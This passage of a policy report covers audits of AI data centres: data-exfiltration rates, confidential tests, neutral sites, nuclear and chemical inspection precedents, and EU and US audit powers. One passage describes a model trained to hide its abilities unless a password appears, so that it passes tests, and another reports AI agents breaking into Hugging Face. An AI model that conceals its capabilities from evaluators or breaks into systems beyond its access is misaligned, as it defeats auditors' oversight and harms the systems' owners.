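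| A customer's million-token query | 2 megabytes | 4.4 hours | The cluster or building |
| A floor plan showing cameras and guard posts | 1 megabyte | 2.2 hours | The cluster or building |
| A training method, written up in three pages | 9 kilobytes | 72 seconds | The run's records |
| The fact that an army rents 5,000 of the chips | 100 bytes | Under a second | The cluster or building |

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, but the weights are hard to smuggle out because there are so many of them. At one byte per parameter, the calculation is

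10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10^9 seconds,

or about 250 years. A thief could compress the weights first. Researchers have shrunk a model's weights 16-fold with little loss of ability, which would cut the time to about 16 years. They guess that 100-fold compression is feasible, which would cut it to two and a half.

A limit on outgoing data does much less to protect a training method. To hold back the three pages for a year, the operator would have to limit leaks to one bit every seven minutes, a rate over 400,000 times lower than Cankaya's estimate. A person who has read the pages can also remember them. Harack and colleagues think the code for training algorithms may be the most sensitive part of a declaration, because it contains many of the developer's discoveries. If methods improve by a factor of three each year, a rival a year behind that learned all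 of them at once would gain as much as if it had tripled its chips.

Wider access could also expose customers' data, and even a small amount can be sensitive. An auditor might read a medical record while checking a sample of queries, or recover customers' data from its instruments' readings. Harack and colleagues cite a finding that 1,000 readings a second of a chip's power draw can leak data from the model it is running, even when the chip's privacy features are on. They don't think aggregated readings pose the same danger. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took ten million readings a second, whereas Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulated facility meter needed only two a second. The facility meter would be safer for customers but less likely to detect a second training run beside the declared one.

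Harack and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an inspector walking through a data centre would notice anything highly sensitive with unaided senses. The inspector would see the layout, equipment and cabling, which the visit is meant to check. Walking past a new weapon could reveal sensitive information, however, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from military hardware. This is easier to do for a new campus than for one where the two already share a building.

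Training methods are most exposed when an auditor investigates the developer's staff and plans rather than its buildings. One long interview with a senior researcher could reveal more of a developer's valuable knowledge than power meters on all 100,000 chips. METR's team at Anthropic can hear how the company trains its models without entering a server hall, which is partly why Anthropic withholds model architecture from the team.

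### What each protection costs the auditor

Operators may worry first that the auditor's equipment, such as a network tap or sensor, contains hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that all sides agree on one simple, open-source design and perhaps develop it together. Operators could oversee the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. They could also physically limit what the devices send. Without an internet connection, the devices can't easily pass secrets to the auditor or receive a command sent to thousands of them at once to sabotage the chips.

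These precautions leave the auditor less certain. A simple device measures less than a complicated one, and anyone who wants to cheat can study the published design to find out what it misses. Harack and colleagues would accept this risk for the equipment, because outsiders could also study the design and earn rewards for reporting flaws, but they would keep at least some of the test questions secret.

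The auditor can also agree to receive only the result of a test, which might be a single "pass" or "fail". Some AI chips already support this through confidential computing, in which two parties encrypt their data and the chip uses it only to run a program that both have approved. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried out confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

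A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so an auditor would need 72,000 answers to extract the three pages. But a rival that already suspects which technique the developer uses needs only one answer, from a test that looks for that technique in the developer's code. Harack and colleagues would therefore let the developer read each test's code and refuse any test that would reveal too much.

The auditor has to choose between hiding its test, which the developer may refuse to run, and showing it, which lets the developer prepare. For example, a developer could train a model to conceal most of its abilities unless a query contains a password, and the model would pass ordinary tests. The auditor might discover the password by inspecting the training code and data, but these are what the developer least wants to show. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to keep proposing different tests to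 each other and say it is unclear where this would end.

Confidential computing also depends on chips that nobody can break into. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current generation or the next will be secure enough. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing features. Some flaws are in the hardware itself, so the only way to fix them is to replace the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

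**Analysis inside the facility.** An auditor that doesn't trust the operator's chips can bring its own to the site. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster that the auditor supplies, guards and runs in a room the operator controls. The operator can block radio signals with a metal enclosure, watch the screens and check that nobody leaves with a hard drive. Somebody could still take a bribe, but operators already run that risk in their own data centres.

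Rival governments might prefer a neutral site. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a third country that both sides would build and monitor. Neither could enter without the other's agreement. Both would send it their encrypted data and receive only the results. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if somebody attacked the building. A government that expected to fail a test could use the same right to destroy the evidence, though that would look much like an admission of guilt.

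Cutting the site off from all networks would protect the secrets better, but then neither side could easily monitor the equipment remotely. Nobody has publicly shown how to secure such a building against a determined state. Harack and colleagues regard the neutral data centre as a crux because several of their proposals depend on it.

Automated tests will sometimes give unclear results, and a human assessor might then need to look at the data. Operators could not erase what the assessor remembers, as they can with a computer. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors could work inside the neutral site and report one bit for each judgement. Afterwards they might be barred from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In an extreme case they would live in isolation for years, seeing the most sensitive material first and doing less sensitive work for the rest of the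 time. Harack and colleagues think isolation would be unworkable in most situations. Even the work restriction would probably deter many of the experts best able to recognise a disguised training run.

Inspectors who only visit server halls need much lighter restrictions. The operator's staff could escort them throughout, as host countries do with nuclear inspectors, and follow an agreed route. This keeps inspectors away from covered equipment and other tenants' rooms, but an undeclared cluster could be in one of those rooms. The two sides could also start with inspectors from a neutral organisation and later let each government send its own. Until then, each government would have to rely on someone else's judgement of what the inspectors saw.

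Some secrets lose value with age, so the operator could delay revealing them. It might give the auditor a hash of its list of sensitive sites now and disclose the entries one at a time over several years. The hash would stop the operator from changing the list, but a false entry could go unnoticed until the auditor asked to see it.

Governments could also exempt a few sites altogether, at least at first. The number and size of the exemptions would still give rivals a hint of how much of a country's computing was military. The exemptions would also leave a gap, because a single exempt site could be large enough to train a model above the EU threshold.

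### How much risk do outsiders add?

Whether these protections are worthwhile depends on how safe the secrets are without an audit, and most developers' secrets do not seem very safe. In 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that no civilian AI data centre was believed to be able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities. No inspector was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

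An escorted visitor to the server hall adds little risk if a state can already steal the model's weights over the network. The visitor adds more risk where existing protection is good, such as at a military cluster with no outside connection. A training method that only ten researchers know is also more likely to leak once an auditor learns it.

An embedded evaluator is probably best compared with an employee. METR's team at Anthropic adds six people whom a spy could bribe or deceive. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over information-sharing. They were employees, not auditors, and the accusation against them doesn't establish that any harm followed, but it suggests that a developer may worry as much about what its staff tell outsiders as about what outsiders find for themselves.

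If an auditor works for several developers, one successful attack on its computers could expose all of them, when an attacker might otherwise have had to hack each one separately. The auditor's security therefore has to be at least as good as its most careful client's, or the sensitive material has to stay on the clients' premises.

Monitoring equipment also creates new routes for hackers, because it must send out information fairly continuously. Harack and colleagues hope that the extra money and attention would more than make up for this. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne argues that developers should treat the ability to prove what a data centre is doing as part of its security. Outsiders could have access to tamper-evident security cameras, and chips could certify a model's general architecture without revealing its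 weights. Customers and regulators would benefit from this proof. But much of the technology exists only in separate pieces, and Aarne says it needs more research and common standards.

### Spying and targeting

A government may fear that its rival wants inspections for reasons unrelated to AI training. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he thought they might reveal how his security services protected him and so help foreign powers attack his regime. Harack and colleagues cite the case as an example of how severe the tradeoff can become. They also warn that a state could abuse challenge inspections by asking to see a place it was curious about for other reasons.

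If armed forces come to depend on AI chips, a complete list of the data centres that house them would give an attacker a list of targets, even if the inspectors behaved perfectly. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Governments could protect known sites with physical shielding and the threat of retaliation. The list would add little for the largest civilian campuses, since satellites can already see them. The fear is more reasonable for small military clusters that a rival hasn't found.

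Harack and colleagues suggest putting military chips in data centres built into shipping containers. Inspectors could check a container and fit it with monitoring equipment before the army moved it to a secret location. The monitoring data would then have to be kept from revealing that location, which even a timestamped sensor reading could do. If several sensors in known places recorded the same loud noise or electromagnetic pulse, a rival could work out the container's position from the differences in arrival time. Analysing the readings only inside a secure facility would reduce this danger. But the auditor could not make surprise visits and would have to trust that the seals and sensors were still working.

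Secrets can also leak from the auditor to the operator. Suppose a government gives its rival a confidential description of its power grid so the rival can check for undeclared data centres. The rival's questions might reveal which sites its satellites and spies had already found, and the answers might reveal more about the grid than the government intended. Harack and colleagues think this method has potential but do not solve either problem.

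### Friedman's objection to "trustless" verification

Much of this equipment is meant to let rivals verify each other's behaviour without trusting each other. Friedman argues that Plan A's version isn't "genuinely trustless". The United States and China would have to trust the chip count, the devices and the inspectors, as well as the rules for classifying work, the standards of evidence and whoever settled disputes.

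A jointly vetted power meter can show that a group of chips drew more power than expected, but somebody still has to decide whether this counts as undeclared training. With the protections above, each side usually has to trust a design that its own engineers can examine, rather than a rival's good intentions.

A second reply is that no single device or inspector has to be fully trustworthy if several independent checks cover the same chips. Harack and colleagues give the example of one check that a cheat would get past 20% of the time and another that it would get past 5% of the time. If the two are independent, the cheat gets past both only

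0.20 × 0.05 = 1%

of the time. Two devices from the same factory, or two checks that depend on the same inspectors, would not be independent. Each extra check may also expose something new, so the auditor's gain in certainty can come at the operator's expense.

Neither reply deals with the political half of the criticism. The two countries may disagree over what to share on purpose, and better sensors can't resolve that. Friedman points out that Plan A would deliberately give China access to advanced algorithms, which Washington might reject no matter how well inspections protected everything else. China's leaders might prefer a weaker AI industry of their own to a shared one that opened sensitive research to foreigners.

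Plan A would also place some Chinese data centres in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them if the agreement broke down. This is meant to give both countries a strong reason to comply. Friedman replies that a government might be tempted to seize or sabotage such exposed sites first, or to destroy them during a false alarm. Harack and colleagues are more favourable to placing computing power in neutral territory, and suggest that countries could increase the amount gradually and in step.

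The limited civilian inspections that Friedman prefers would expose few military secrets and be easy to reverse. They might suit the two governments, if combined with shared tests for particular catastrophic abilities, while each learned whether to trust the other's inspectors.

### Who holds the auditor's data

Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could centralise information and power. An auditor covering every large developer might hold a map of the world's AI chips, test results for unreleased models and samples of code. A government that controlled the auditor could help a favoured company, pressure its competitors or pass their methods to its own laboratories.

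The most reliable safeguard is for the auditor never to receive the data. In the design by Harack and colleagues, operators keep their own hardware and files, and the auditor holds only hashes and results. Using neutral data centres in several countries would prevent any one host from demanding concessions by threatening to shut its site down. A map of where the chips are is harder to avoid, because inspectors need to know where to go. Baker and colleagues limit the scale of work covered, which would at least leave small users off the map.

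The danger is greater if the monitoring system can also switch chips off. Under Plan A, either the United States or China could use that power in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a milder system in which chips need regular licences to keep working, but the operator issues the licences and the auditor only sees them.

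If five parties share control of licensing and every licence needs a key from each, any of them can block a licence, and an attacker who destroys one key stops all future licences. Harack and colleagues therefore think negotiators should also consider voting rules that don't require everyone to agree. If any three of the five keys were enough, the system would survive the loss of two, but three parties acting together could override the others.

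These arrangements do more to protect governments from one another than to protect people from their own government. Friedman notes that AI could further concentrate power in China's party-state even if China never led the world in it. A national register of who owns AI chips and what they use them for could add to that power, and a foreign government with a key to the licensing system would have little reason to object.

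## What nuclear and chemical inspections show

Governments weighed similar risks when they decided how much foreign inspectors could see of their nuclear sites and chemical plants. At first, IAEA inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared facilities. The agency's member states widened what inspectors could examine in the 1990s, after Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

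### Iraq before 1991

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. The details are in a model agreement of 1972, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints. On a routine visit, inspectors could read the facility's records and enter only its "strategic points". These were places agreed with the state beforehand, which together gave enough information to measure the declared material. Inspectors usually had to give a week's notice, or 24 hours for plants and stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that weapons need.)

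The amount of inspection also depended on what the state had declared. For a plant that handled those sensitive materials, the yearly maximum was

30 × √*E* person-days,

where *E* is the amount of material in kilograms, adjusted for enrichment, and the maximum is never below 450. A plant with 900 kilograms of plutonium could therefore receive up to 900 person-days a year, or three inspectors working full time. A building with no declared material added nothing to *E*, whatever was going on inside.

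Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Al Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, a Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider rights, and they found that in other buildings across the site Iraq had separated plutonium, converted uranium into the forms that enrichment needs, and built and operated machines that enrich uranium with magnets. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy, describes these findings.

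Some of what Iraq had declared was correct. It had reported large imports of uranium concentrate from Niger and Portugal and hadn't misused them. But it had also produced more than 100 tons of its own, which wasn't yet pure enough to require reporting. Inspectors could verify the declared uranium without learning about the rest.

Inspectors with access to all of Tuwaitha would probably have found the laboratories there, but not the larger plants, which Iraq had built elsewhere. These included a uranium conversion plant, two electromagnetic enrichment plants and a nuclear weapons factory, though not all of them were operating yet. Iraq didn't have to report some of these sites, because a state could wait to report a new facility until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it.

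The IAEA could have asked for a "special inspection", which allowed it to visit other places if its information was inadequate. Rosenthal and colleagues write that officials came to see this as a confrontational step that required a compelling case. At least one government had suspected the enrichment plant at Tarmiya before the war. Even if the IAEA had received that tip a year earlier, it might not have had a plausible way to follow it up.

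An auditor who could inspect only the 60,000 declared chips on the example campus would be in much the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha. Iraq's experience is good evidence that this scope is too narrow to rule out other training. It is also evidence against limiting audits to the campus, since Iraq kept its laboratories beside the declared facilities but its factories elsewhere.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

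In North Korea, the IAEA found signs of undeclared work by examining declared facilities. The country's agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and wiped surfaces inside the equipment to collect particles. Analysis of the samples indicated several operations rather than one. The plutonium and the waste also didn't match each other, according to an IAEA report.

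Waste could show how much plutonium North Korea had really produced. According to an IAEA statement, separating a larger amount could leave many thousands of cubic metres of waste, which only a suitable facility could store. The United States supplied satellite images of two undeclared structures near the separation plant that looked like waste stores someone had tried to disguise. IAEA officials made brief visits in September 1992. That winter Hans Blix, the agency's director general, asked to return and take samples, still relying on an earlier invitation rather than his formal powers.

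The dispute then escalated quickly:

- On 9 February 1993, Blix requested a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea agreed to keep discussing the inconsistencies but refused access, as a United Nations document records. It said that the buildings were military.
- On 25 February, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member states, backed the request and gave North Korea three months to comply.
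- On 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT.
- On 1 April, the Board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council.
- On 8 April, the IAEA said it would consider arrangements to protect any military aspects of the two sites.
- On 11 May, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. United Nations records give the vote as 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

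None of this got inspectors into the two sites. The United States negotiated directly with North Korea, and the two countries agreed to freeze the declared facilities under IAEA supervision. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The IAEA had done its part well by finding the contradiction, identifying the places that might explain it and reporting the refusal. Baker and colleagues conclude from nuclear practice that other states can presume a country that refuses inspection is hiding a violation. An agreement can also make refusal itself a violation. If the operator of the example campus then refused to open a second hall, the auditor could report a breach without proving what was inside, but still wouldn't know whether the hall held 1,000 chips or 40,000.

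**South Africa** shows how much more inspectors can learn when a state cooperates. It joined the NPT in 1991 without mentioning that it had built nuclear weapons, but it let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. They investigated two places they would have missed if confined to the Pelindaba nuclear site: an abandoned facility just outside its security fence, and a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, questions about these places and some gaps in the inventory contributed to the government's decision to admit in 1993 that it had made six weapons and dismantled them.

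### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a second agreement that states can add to the first.

| | Model agreement of 1972 | Additional Protocol of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Access on a declared site | Agreed strategic points | Any place on the site |
| Buildings the state describes | Those that handle nuclear material | Every building on the site, with a map |
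| Usual notice | One week, or 24 hours for some sensitive plants and stores | 24 hours, or two hours for places on a site that inspectors are already visiting |
| Access elsewhere | Special inspection after consulting the state | Other places linked to nuclear work, and places the IAEA chooses for environmental samples |

The state draws the boundary of a "site" in the information it gives the IAEA, but by definition the site includes nearby installations that provide essential services, such as waste treatment and storage. The IAEA can also ask about activities outside the boundary that it thinks are connected with the site's work. An AI agreement could similarly define a site by its shared power, cooling and network. The operator of the example campus then couldn't exclude a second hall on the same power supply by drawing the boundary around the first.

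Inspectors who are already checking a declared reactor can ask to see the building next door on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. That makes it much harder to prepare the building for a visit.

The NPT Briefing Book also describes the protocol's limits on these rights. Inspectors must not check everything systematically. They can select places on a site to check for undeclared work, but they can enter most other places only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They must give their reasons in writing, normally visit during working hours, and usually let the state explain an inconsistency before asking for access.

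The state can request managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that hide secrets unrelated to the check. It can do this to protect commercial information, to meet safety or security needs, or to stop knowledge about making weapons from spreading. The limits must still let inspectors get credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear work in the place they visit. A state can therefore use managed access to restrict what inspectors see in a room, but it shouldn't be able to use it to hide what the room is for.

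Inspectors have weaker rights outside declared sites. If a state can't provide access to a location the IAEA has chosen for sampling, it may offer an adjacent location or another way to answer the IAEA's question. Rosenthal and colleagues accordingly describe the protocol as especially strong at facilities and their sites. The protocol would have given inspectors a right to enter the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, but they would have needed some reason to look for the factories.

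The protocol is voluntary. The IAEA counted 141 states with one in force on 31 March 2023. In 2009, Iran, Egypt and Brazil were among the states with more than one nuclear facility that had not adopted it. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers have protocols too, but on terms they chose. The United States accepted all the measures, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with countries without nuclear weapons. This weakens the precedent for AI, because an agreement between the United States and China would need its fullest inspections in recognised nuclear powers, which nuclear inspectors examine least.

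### Chemical plants and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has covered a large civilian industry since it took effect in 1997, because many chemicals that can go into weapons also have ordinary uses. It lists the most relevant chemicals in schedules and requires countries to declare plants that handle more than certain amounts of them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit some of these plants.

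The American Chemical Society describes these routine visits as cooperative checks of declarations. From April 1997 to June 2014, the OPCW carried out over 5,500 inspections of all kinds and visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that countries had declared. About three-fifths of those sites had therefore still not been visited after 17 years.

The Convention distinguishes a plant, the unit that makes or uses a listed chemical, from the plant site around it. For chemicals on Schedule 2, which have some industrial uses, inspectors concentrate on the declared plant. They can ask to see other parts of the site to clear up an ambiguity, and the state must allow it, under managed access if no other arrangement exists. Inspectors have less freedom with the more widely used chemicals on Schedule 3, because they and the state have to agree on how far access beyond the declared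 plant goes.

AI chips are closer to the Schedule 3 chemicals in that most of their uses are lawful. A data-centre agreement could follow the same pattern, with the auditor starting with the declared run and gaining access to the other 40,000 chips only after finding a discrepancy. However, if the declaration were well kept, the auditor might never have grounds to examine those chips.

The Convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to do so, so the suspected state has no veto. The Convention's Verification Annex sets out the timetable:

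1. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.
2. It must bring them to the perimeter of the site within 36 hours of landing. It can propose a different perimeter from the one the accuser requested. The inspectors meanwhile monitor the exits and can check vehicles as they leave.
3. It must let them inside within 108 hours of landing.
4. They then have up to 84 hours to inspect, unless the state agrees to more.

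At its slowest, this process gives the state five days between the first notice and an inspector's entry. That may be tolerable for chemical weapons, since traces can survive a clean-up and inspectors can watch the gates for trucks. Auditors of AI training compute would have no similar way to watch an operator delete files.

Under the Convention's managed access rules, the state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and restrict chemical analysis to the listed chemicals and their breakdown products. It can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random to inspect. If something is hidden in one of a site's 20 similar buildings, inspectors who choose ten have a 50% chance of picking that building. They would also have to recognise what they saw, and logging off the computers in a data centre would hide what they had come to check.

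### Why nobody has asked for one

From 1997 to at least 2021, no state requested a challenge inspection. The only ones held were exercises, such as a trial in the United States that the OPCW reported completing in August 2001.

One explanation is that the Chemical Weapons Convention works. States may comply because they could face a challenge inspection, and milder steps may settle most doubts. For example, a state can ask the Executive Council to clarify a suspicious situation and, if its concern remains after 60 days, call for a special session of all the members.

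The record doesn't fit this explanation very well. In the Convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it and Iran denied the charge, but the United States never requested an inspection. A state may hesitate to request one because naming a location could reveal how its spies found it, or because the other side might demand an inspection in return.

An accuser may also fear that the inspectors will find nothing. Suppose it is 70% sure of a violation, and an inspection would find evidence of a real violation half the time. There is then a 65% chance that the inspectors find nothing. If so, the accuser should still think a violation slightly more likely than not, at about 54%, but the suspect could say publicly that inspectors had cleared it. A government that can impose sanctions without an inspection may prefer to avoid that risk.

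*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) criticises states for not using challenge inspections. On 14 April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria in response to a chemical attack in Douma a week earlier. The article argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions its choice of one target. An inspection would still have needed Syria's cooperation, and North Korea had shown that a formal demand can achieve little against a government determined to refuse.

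These explanations aren't exclusive, and disuse alone doesn't show whether a procedure deters everyone or intimidates the states that would have to invoke it. The cases of Iran and Syria suggest that reluctance is at least part of the reason. Because challenge inspections have never been used, an AI agreement that relied on them for undeclared sites would rely on a procedure with no record of success. The Additional Protocol's visits at two hours' notice look like a better model for declared campuses because asking to see the next building is much less accusatory.

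### How far the comparison carries over

Researchers who design AI verification methods draw heavily on nuclear practice, as Baker and colleagues did for their four subgoals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods and gives precedents for them from other fields. For example, the IAEA uses satellite images to evaluate states' reports and plan inspections.

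Wasil and colleagues suggest that infrared cameras could detect the heat from a large data centre's chips even if the building were disguised. They also describe ways to defeat such a search, including building underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water or placing the data centre inside a power plant. Even when outside evidence identifies a suspicious building, it may not show what happens inside. In Iraq, the first inspectors sent to Tarmiya after the Gulf War were told to look for a different method of uranium enrichment from the one used there.

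The comparison is much weaker once inspectors are inside a facility. In North Korea, particles on the equipment contradicted the declaration months or years after the work that left them. A chip used last month to train an undeclared model, and now used to serve customers, carries no such trace. The trained weights would be evidence if they were still in storage, but the operator could delete or move them.

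Shavit's snapshots and the hashes in Cankaya's designs are attempts to create an artificial residue for computing. They work only if the equipment is in place before training starts. Inspectors could still detect North Korea's undeclared work even though it had probably begun before the country's agreement with the IAEA took effect. An auditor arriving at a newly discovered data centre could count the chips but might learn almost nothing about how they had been used. Wasil and colleagues think inspections could probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips logged their own activity.

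Accounting has the same problem. Nuclear inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = amount in the records − amount physically present.

If nuclear inspectors find a kilogram of material unaccounted for, they can weigh the material again the next week. Compute accounting is similar in form, but nobody can measure a chip-hour again after it has passed. In the hypothetical account of the example campus, 4 million chip-hours were unexplained, and the auditor could investigate them only through existing records and readings. The chips themselves are more like uranium, since inspectors can recount them as often as they wish.

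Short-notice inspections are also better at detecting hidden chips than hidden computation. If the 40,000 other chips sit 72 to a rack, they fill about 556 racks. To remove them all, the operator would have to move one rack every two and a half minutes with 24 hours' notice, or one every 13 seconds with two hours' notice. A cluster of 1,000 chips fills only 14 racks, so the operator might be able to remove it in a day but probably not in two hours. Either period is more than enough time to stop a training run and load a chatbot on the same chips. Nuclear notice periods would therefore work better for an agreement that limited how many chips a country could have than for one that limited how the chips were used.

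Suspicious equipment is also harder to recognise in AI inspections. An undeclared machine for enriching uranium is strong evidence of a violation because it has few other purposes, whereas an undeclared AI chip might be running a weather model. An agreement can remove this ambiguity by prohibiting anyone from holding more than a set number of undeclared chips, whatever their use, as MIRI's draft would. Tracking those chips would go further than the nuclear precedent in one respect. Under the Additional Protocol, states report exports of specialised nuclear equipment, but not of goods that also have ordinary uses, as AI chips do.

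Thresholds are a problem in both fields. Rosenthal and colleagues say that the 1970 nuclear rules had to leave out early-stage material to remain affordable, and that this became harder to justify as enrichment grew cheaper and more accessible. Falling training costs could weaken the case for any size threshold on the clusters an auditor may inspect, and could do so faster than cheaper enrichment did for the nuclear rules.

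A dispute over access could also last as long as the training that caused it. In North Korea's case, 91 days passed between the request for a special inspection and the Security Council's vote. 3,200 chips would need about that long to train a model at the EU threshold.

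## Who may widen an audit, and on what grounds

An auditor who has to negotiate access after a dispute begins may arrive too late to learn anything. Laws and treaties can shorten the delay by settling in advance who may extend an audit and what evidence they need. The European Union has settled more of this in advance than California or New York, but its right to enter buildings covers AI products more clearly than model training.

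### Powers in force in December 2026

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's official text, lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider must keep on its model, and any other information it needs to check that the provider complies with the Act. Because a request may cover whatever is needed to check the provider's compliance, it can probably extend beyond the declared model. If the Commission suspected that the developer on the example campus had trained a second model without giving notice, it could ask for the scheduler log of the other 40,000 chips. It couldn't use the article to question a bank that only rents some of those chips, because the bank doesn't provide a model.

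*Article 92*, from the same European Commission text, lets the Commission evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. This power is narrower because it gives access only to the model concerned, and the article doesn't mention entering buildings.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that access may include source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators looked at. These measures must suit the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator could ask for access to the other 40,000 chips if they were serving the declared model to customers, because they would then be hosting it. The rules offer no obvious way to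 examine those chips if they were training a different model.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement could be a problem for organisations such as METR and Apollo, which know the developers well because they already work inside them.

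Amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 gave inspectors a right of entry. The text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the new Article 75a, officials of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its rooms. If the company obstructs them, they can ask national authorities to bring in the police. They can also order a company to retain data, which is important when the evidence is a log that somebody could delete.

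These powers apply to AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The rules on a model's training compute are in a different part of the Act, which includes no equivalent right of entry. It is also unclear whether a company's premises include a data hall where it only rents chips.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), written by a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports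 that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Even so, a provider that ignores a request under Article 91 can be fined. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request doesn't imply a breach. None of these accounts mentions questions about training compute.

Territory limits all of these powers. About three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, according to a figure cited by Erben and colleagues. If the example campus were in Texas, the Commission could fine the developer for withholding records but couldn't send inspectors to count the chips.

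American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and summarise for the state the risks from models they use internally. A second model trained on the other 40,000 chips would have taken about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the law would cover it even if the developer never released it. But the law doesn't give any auditor the right to look for it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centres on published safety plans and incident reports.

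Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers' models, with each body setting out its own approach to auditing. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence. Neither bill settled how much of a data centre an auditor could examine.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an auditor's access depends on the company's consent.

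| Power | Records | Model | Staff | Premises | Work outside the declared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | Yes | No | No | No | If the Commission needs it to check the provider's compliance |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Source code | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Yes | AI systems built on it | Yes | Yes, in the EU | If it falls within the subject of the inspection |
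| California SB 53 | Published plans and reports to the state | No | Only those who come forward | No | Summaries of risks from internal use |
| White House Accord | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent |

### How courts limit searches

The new European inspection powers resemble those in competition law. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* made the same comparison about an earlier draft. EU courts have often ruled on how far competition inspectors may look, and would probably apply similar limits to AI inspectors.

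In January 2009 the European Commission inspected Nexans, a French cable maker suspected of taking part in a cartel. The inspection decision covered electric cables in general, but the Commission's evidence concerned only high-voltage underwater and underground cables. In 2012 the EU's General Court annulled the decision as far as it covered other cables. The court accepted that inspectors may have to look at a document to find out whether it is relevant, as long as they leave it alone if it isn't.

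Suppose the AI Office had evidence that a developer had misreported its use of 5,000 rented chips in March. Following *Nexans*, it could probably justify inspecting the developer's use of those chips, but not every tenant's work for the whole year. Inspectors could read the data center's allocation log to see which racks the developer was using. If a rack turned out to belong to another tenant, such as a bank, they would not be allowed to examine its contents.

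In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Commission had inspected the German railway company in 2011 over its pricing of electricity for trains. Before the visit, it had also told its officials about a separate complaint about a subsidiary that ran freight terminals. The officials found documents about the terminals, and the Commission used them to justify further inspections. The Court of Justice annulled the decisions ordering those inspections because the officials had known about the other complaint in advance and it was outside the stated subject of their search.

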